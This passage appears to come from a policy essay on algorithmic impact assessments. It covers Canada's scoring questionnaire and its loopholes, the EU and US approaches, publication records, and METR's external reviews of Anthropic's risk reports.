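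### Whether a flawed assessment is worth having

Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, shares the worry that companies will bend the rules to suit themselves, but he is more hopeful about the result. He says an assessment should make developers think about harm early enough to prevent it, and should create a record of their decisions and tests. He expects the first aim to fail in many companies, because the law has to rely on their expertise, which lets them protect their profits and avoid liability. He expects only companies that feel a social obligation to improve their designs much.

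The record can still be useful. Selbst argues that legislators know too little about software to regulate it well, because private companies develop most of it in secret. Legislators would learn something about how developers make choices and which effects they test for, even if compliance were incomplete. Keeping records might also change the industry's culture over time. Selbst regards assessments as a second-best policy and admits that they carry a political risk, since reformers who get only one chance to pass a law may waste it on a stopgap. He also accepts that some technologies, such as face recognition, may need stricter rules immediately.

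This argument is convincing only if companies change their conduct more than they distort the record. The two are hard to separate, because a company that chooses what to measure also chooses what the record will contain. It may prefer not to look for certain harms, because it can be liable for ignoring a danger it knows about. Still, a regulator who read fifty assessments of hiring software and found that none tested the effect on disabled applicants would learn something from the omission. This requires that the regulator receive the assessments and that they explain what the companies tested and why, which Selbst's argument also needs and a ticked box would not provide.

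A recent series of reviews by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, illustrates the dispute. The AI company Anthropic writes risk reports on its own models and publishes versions of them. It sets its own warning thresholds and decides how to describe its results. The reports deal with dangers such as AI speeding up AI research rather than decisions about individuals, so they are not algorithmic impact assessments in the usual sense. METR (2026) reviewed the February 2026 report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, and that a survey cited in the report on the use of models gave little evidence about the overall risk.

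In its next public report, in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

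This supports Selbst, because a company's internal record let an outsider correct the public's impression. The terms of the reviews fit the concerns of Metcalf and colleagues better. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a lighter review of another section, relied only on the internal report. Anthropic could veto its publication, though it made no redactions. Anthropic did redact parts of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff who worked on that assessment judged that the company was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

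METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It could question the company and publish a judgement, but the reviews gave it no power to order changes. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts cannot examine that evidence, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

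## What governments have required and what the record shows

Since April 2020, Canada's federal departments have had to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before using a new automated system to make or support an administrative decision, meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. This requirement comes from a directive of the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees how the government is run.

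### The case for a standard questionnaire

AI Now's 2018 proposal left each public agency to define its own systems, whereas Canada uses one definition and one questionnaire for about 97 institutions. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers software that replaces or assists human judgement, whether it uses machine learning or simple rules. This includes a tool that ranks job applicants and one that only summarises a file for the official who decides, but not a program that adds up costs or applies a legal age limit. A spreadsheet that officials use to score people would also be covered. New York's task force could not agree on which systems to include.

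Every department answers the same questions and the results are public, so outsiders can compare the answers. The score determines which safeguards a department must adopt. Dawn Hall, an adviser at the Treasury Board Secretariat, stressed this link between risk and safeguards when she spoke to Kaye (2024) for *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*. Departments supply the answers, but the Secretariat writes the questions and decides how many points each answer carries, which limits how far departments can define their own compliance.

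### How the scoring works

An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's questionnaire had 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation (measures that reduce risk). The version in its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, has 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions. The risk questions cover six areas, and the answers add up to a raw score of at most 169 points.

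| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points, with 10 for consultations and 67 for measures such as checking data quality, protecting privacy and letting people appeal. A department that earns at least 80% of these points takes 15% off its raw score. It then divides the result by 169 to get a percentage, which determines the impact level. The safeguards in the next table come from the peer review guide and the 2023 wording of the directive.

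| Impact level | Score | Expert reviewers | Who may make the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | The software | Nobody |
| II | 26–50% | At least one | The software | Nobody |
| III | 51–75% | At least one | A human | The department's deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two | A human | The Treasury Board |

Suppose software that decides claims for disability benefits has a raw score of 88. That is 52% of 169, which puts it at Level III. To earn the 15% deduction, the department needs 80% of 77 mitigation points, or 61.6. With 61 points it gets no deduction. With 62, the system's score falls to 88 × 0.85 = 74.8, which is 44% of 169, and the system drops to Level II. Because of that one point, a human no longer has to make the final decision, and the deputy head, the department's most senior official, no longer has to approve the system.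 Houston's teachers faced a similar threshold between scores of −1.99 and −2.01.

The deduction gives departments a reason to plan safeguards early, but it lets them trade some of the strongest safeguards for weaker ones. With the deduction, any raw score from 51% to just under 60% falls from Level III to Level II, and a system needs a raw score of about 89% to stay in Level IV. A department that scores nothing for consultation can still earn 67 of the 77 points, or 87%, and receive the full deduction.

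A second problem is that, because of the weights, the impact area alone cannot put a system above Level II. This area covers rights, health, economic interests and how easily an official could reverse the decision. A system with the worst possible answer to all 20 questions would score 52 points there, or 31% of the total, and would need about 35 more from other areas to reach Level III. A system that dangerous would probably get some of those points, for instance by using personal data. But the data area has a higher maximum than the impact area, so how a department handles data can matter more to the score than what the system does to people.

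A department that does not know the answer to a question must "select the lowest score option". This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for risk questions it makes the system look safer. If the department in the example did not know the answers to risk questions worth four points, it would record 84 instead of 88. A score of 84 is just under 50%, so the system would be placed in Level II even without any mitigation.

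The instruction makes some sense at the start of design, when departments first fill in the form and cannot yet know many of the answers. Scoring every unknown at the maximum might put harmless projects in Level IV. But departments complete the form again before launch, and by then an unanswered question about risk is a warning sign. No expert has to review the answers at Level I, so a low score may reflect missing knowledge without anyone outside the department noticing.

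### Rating each right separately

In a note dated May 2026, Alessandro Mantelero gives scientists who apply for EU research money a way to assess risks to fundamental rights. He wrote it for the European Commission's research department. Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that applicants rate the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high, based on the probability and severity of the harm, the number of people at risk and the difficulty of repairing the damage. They do not turn the ratings into numbers, add them up or average them.

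Suppose the disability benefits software seriously endangered claimants' health but hardly affected their privacy. Under the Commission's method, the "very high" rating for health would remain separate from the privacy rating. In Canada, it would become a few points out of 169, and low scores elsewhere could outweigh it. The disadvantage of the European method is that officials cannot tell from separate ratings which safeguards to adopt. Assessors must also use more judgement, so their results may be harder to compare across projects.

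The note includes a disclaimer that it is not official EU guidance. According to the note, assessments under data protection law should already consider other rights but give them limited attention in practice. The EU's AI Act will require public bodies that use high-risk AI, and banks and insurers that use AI for certain credit and pricing decisions, to assess the effects on fundamental rights. According to Rijo, this duty begins on 2 December 2027, so there is no European record yet to compare with Canada's.

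### How the directive compares with AI Now's proposal

AI Now called for public notice, a self-assessment, a comment period, access for researchers and a right to challenge. Canada provides the self-assessment in full and parts of the rest.

Under the 2023 wording of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must publish its assessment before it launches a system. From Level II upwards, it must also tell the people affected, in plain language, that software will make or help make the decision. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) traces the publication deadline to amendments in 2023 that also extended the directive to the government's internal services. Departments complete one assessment at the start of design and another just before launch, but they publish only the second. By then they have usually built or bought the software. AI Now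 wanted the public to hear about a system before the agency signed a contract.

The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme that will use the software is normally responsible for the assessment, and has an obvious interest in the programme going ahead. The Secretariat offers advice, but departments do not have to take it. Benoit Deshaies, who directed the Secretariat's responsible AI team, told Kaye that the advice helps departments do better assessments. He also said that IT departments often ran the early assessments, although computer specialists may know little about human rights or law.

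The directive does not provide for a public comment period, and it does not require the department to publish a draft or answer public objections. The questionnaire does ask whom the department consulted, at what stage and whether they raised concerns.

Peer review is the closest equivalent to AI Now's researcher access. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* tells experts to check the department's answers against its documents before launch. If they find an error that calls for a new assessment, they should pause the review until the department has addressed it. They may see bias tests, source code and, where possible, the model. They get this access earlier than outsiders normally would under AI Now's scheme. The directive also preserves the government's right to test a vendor's software and bring in outside auditors. Those rights would have helped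 Houston's school district.

In other respects peer review falls well short of AI Now's version. The department picks the reviewers, who can come from another part of the federal government. They need security clearance, must keep the process confidential and do not have to reproduce the system's results. The department publishes their report, or a plain summary if it can justify withholding the rest. It can reject their recommendations, because the report goes to the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme.

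Someone who loses a benefit can use whatever appeal already exists for that decision, but the directive gives nobody outside government a way to challenge the assessment itself, for instance by arguing that the department's wrong answers produced too low an impact level. If a department breaks the rules, the Treasury Board can take any measure that Canada's Financial Administration Act allows. In Bovens's terms, the department is the actor and the Treasury Board is the forum. This is stronger accountability than a company judging itself, but the department and the Treasury Board belong to the same government.

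The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed tightening some of these rules. Departments would have to record complaints and each time staff overrode the software, make appeals timely and easy to use, and send the Secretariat a compliance summary before launch. The proposed duties did not include a comment period or a right for outsiders to contest an assessment. The government has since amended the directive, and existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a framework for adapting American AI risk guidance to Canadian rules.

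American federal agencies also largely police themselves. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires agencies to complete an impact assessment before deploying "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if it serves as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt this and other minimum safeguards, such as testing and human oversight, or stop using the system. However, an agency's own chief AI officer can waive a safeguard.

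### How many assessments departments have published

Compliance in Canada began slowly. In early 2021, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper's report that departments had submitted only one assessment, from the Treasury Board itself, and that the Department of National Defence had failed to do one. Western News (2024) counted 18 published assessments in April 2024, and Kaye counted 22 that August, nearly half of them for systems at the immigration department.

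Departments published at least five more assessments between November 2024 and November 2025, which would bring the total to 27 or more. These five, all on the Open Government Portal, cover face recognition for passports (2025), a model that helps officials decide applications to extend study permits (2025), inspections of employers who hire temporary foreign workers, a border agency programme that uses face recognition, and police transcription software.

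These numbers are small compared with the federal AI register, which the government released in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in it, from 42 institutions. The ratio of 27 to 409, about 7%, is not a compliance rate, because the register and the directive cover different systems. The register includes early projects that have not launched and AI that does not influence any administrative decision, such as a tool that summarises news, and the directive exempts both. The directive also exempts systems from before April 2020 that departments have not significantly changed, but it covers simple rule-based software that might not appear in a register of AI.

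According to the register, 86% of the systems are for internal use, but that figure doesn't show how many need an assessment. For example, only officials use a program that scores visa applications, but it affects every applicant. To calculate a real compliance rate, a researcher would have to establish which systems influence officials' decisions about people. That would require information about the human discretion, training and uncertainty involved, but Das and colleagues found that the entries leave out much of this while covering technical capabilities and efficiency at length.

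The OECD describes the register as an early version that the government assembled from existing sources, including the published impact assessments, access to information requests and answers to questions in parliament. The register therefore isn't an independent check on departments either, because a system that a department never disclosed anywhere could be missing from both the register and the list of assessments.

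### What applicants and their lawyers learn

The published assessments are useful to at least some of the people they concern. William Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia, relies on them as the main public source about the software that sorts his clients' applications. According to Kaye, when the immigration department assessed a tool for its international youth work programme, it published the questionnaire and its analysis of how the tool affected people of different genders and ages. Tao and other lawyers had asked for such documents before with little success. They learned from the analysis that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the software categorised applicants.

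This supports Selbst's argument that an imperfect assessment can still leave a valuable record. But the most revealing facts were in the additional analysis, not in the score. A department could have met its duty to publish the assessment by releasing only its answers to the standard questions, and the lawyers would have learned much less.

Applicants without a lawyer may learn very little. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the assessment of software that sorts visitor visa applications with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The assessment described safeguards and limited impacts, while applicants tried to work out from one another's experiences how officials reached their decisions. For many, the waiting was itself a harm because delay and uncertainty affected their plans and families, and the assessment did not adequately capture this. The posts can reveal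 a kind of harm that the questionnaire measures badly, but Reddit users are not a representative sample of applicants, and their posts cannot show whether the software caused any particular delay.

The same department's Chinook tool shows how software can go unassessed. Officials have used it since 2018 to condense visa files into simplified views, and lawyers have complained of generic refusals that ignore the evidence. The department answers that Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, is not AI and makes no decisions. Under the current guide, those points would not exempt a new tool, because the directive covers summaries that officials use to decide whether someone is eligible. But Chinook might be exempt because of its age, unless the department has significantly modified it since April 2020.

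### Whether completing an assessment changes anyone's mind

An assessment can also work without an outside reader if it changes how the people who fill it in think. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023) tested this with 38 university students in a single 80-minute class. The students worked in teams of three or four, playing a machine learning scientist, a product manager and representatives of the users. Each team assessed an imaginary video chatbot that either talked to the public or interviewed job applicants. The teams used Canada's questionnaire, a form from a council of US federal technology officials or one from Microsoft.

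Afterwards, half the students chose a different value, such as fairness or safety, as the most urgent for their product. Their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale, and their excitement fell from 4.11 to 3.94. Johnson and Heidari did not test whether these changes were statistically significant. No team discussed its product without a form, so some of the change may have come from the conversation alone.

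The differences between the forms are better evidence. Five students who used Microsoft's form listed stereotyping as a new concern, and nobody who used the others did. Several students who used the American form, the only one with a question about children, began to worry about them. Students who used Canada's questionnaire mentioned audit trails and the economic effects of automation. The forms seem to have directed the students' attention, which is encouraging when the questions are good. It also means assessors may overlook a harm, such as months of waiting for a visa, if the form has no question about it.

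The students had no product to defend or launch date to meet. An official who has already spent money on a system has stronger reasons to play down a new concern, and the class could not test whether the form would prevent that.
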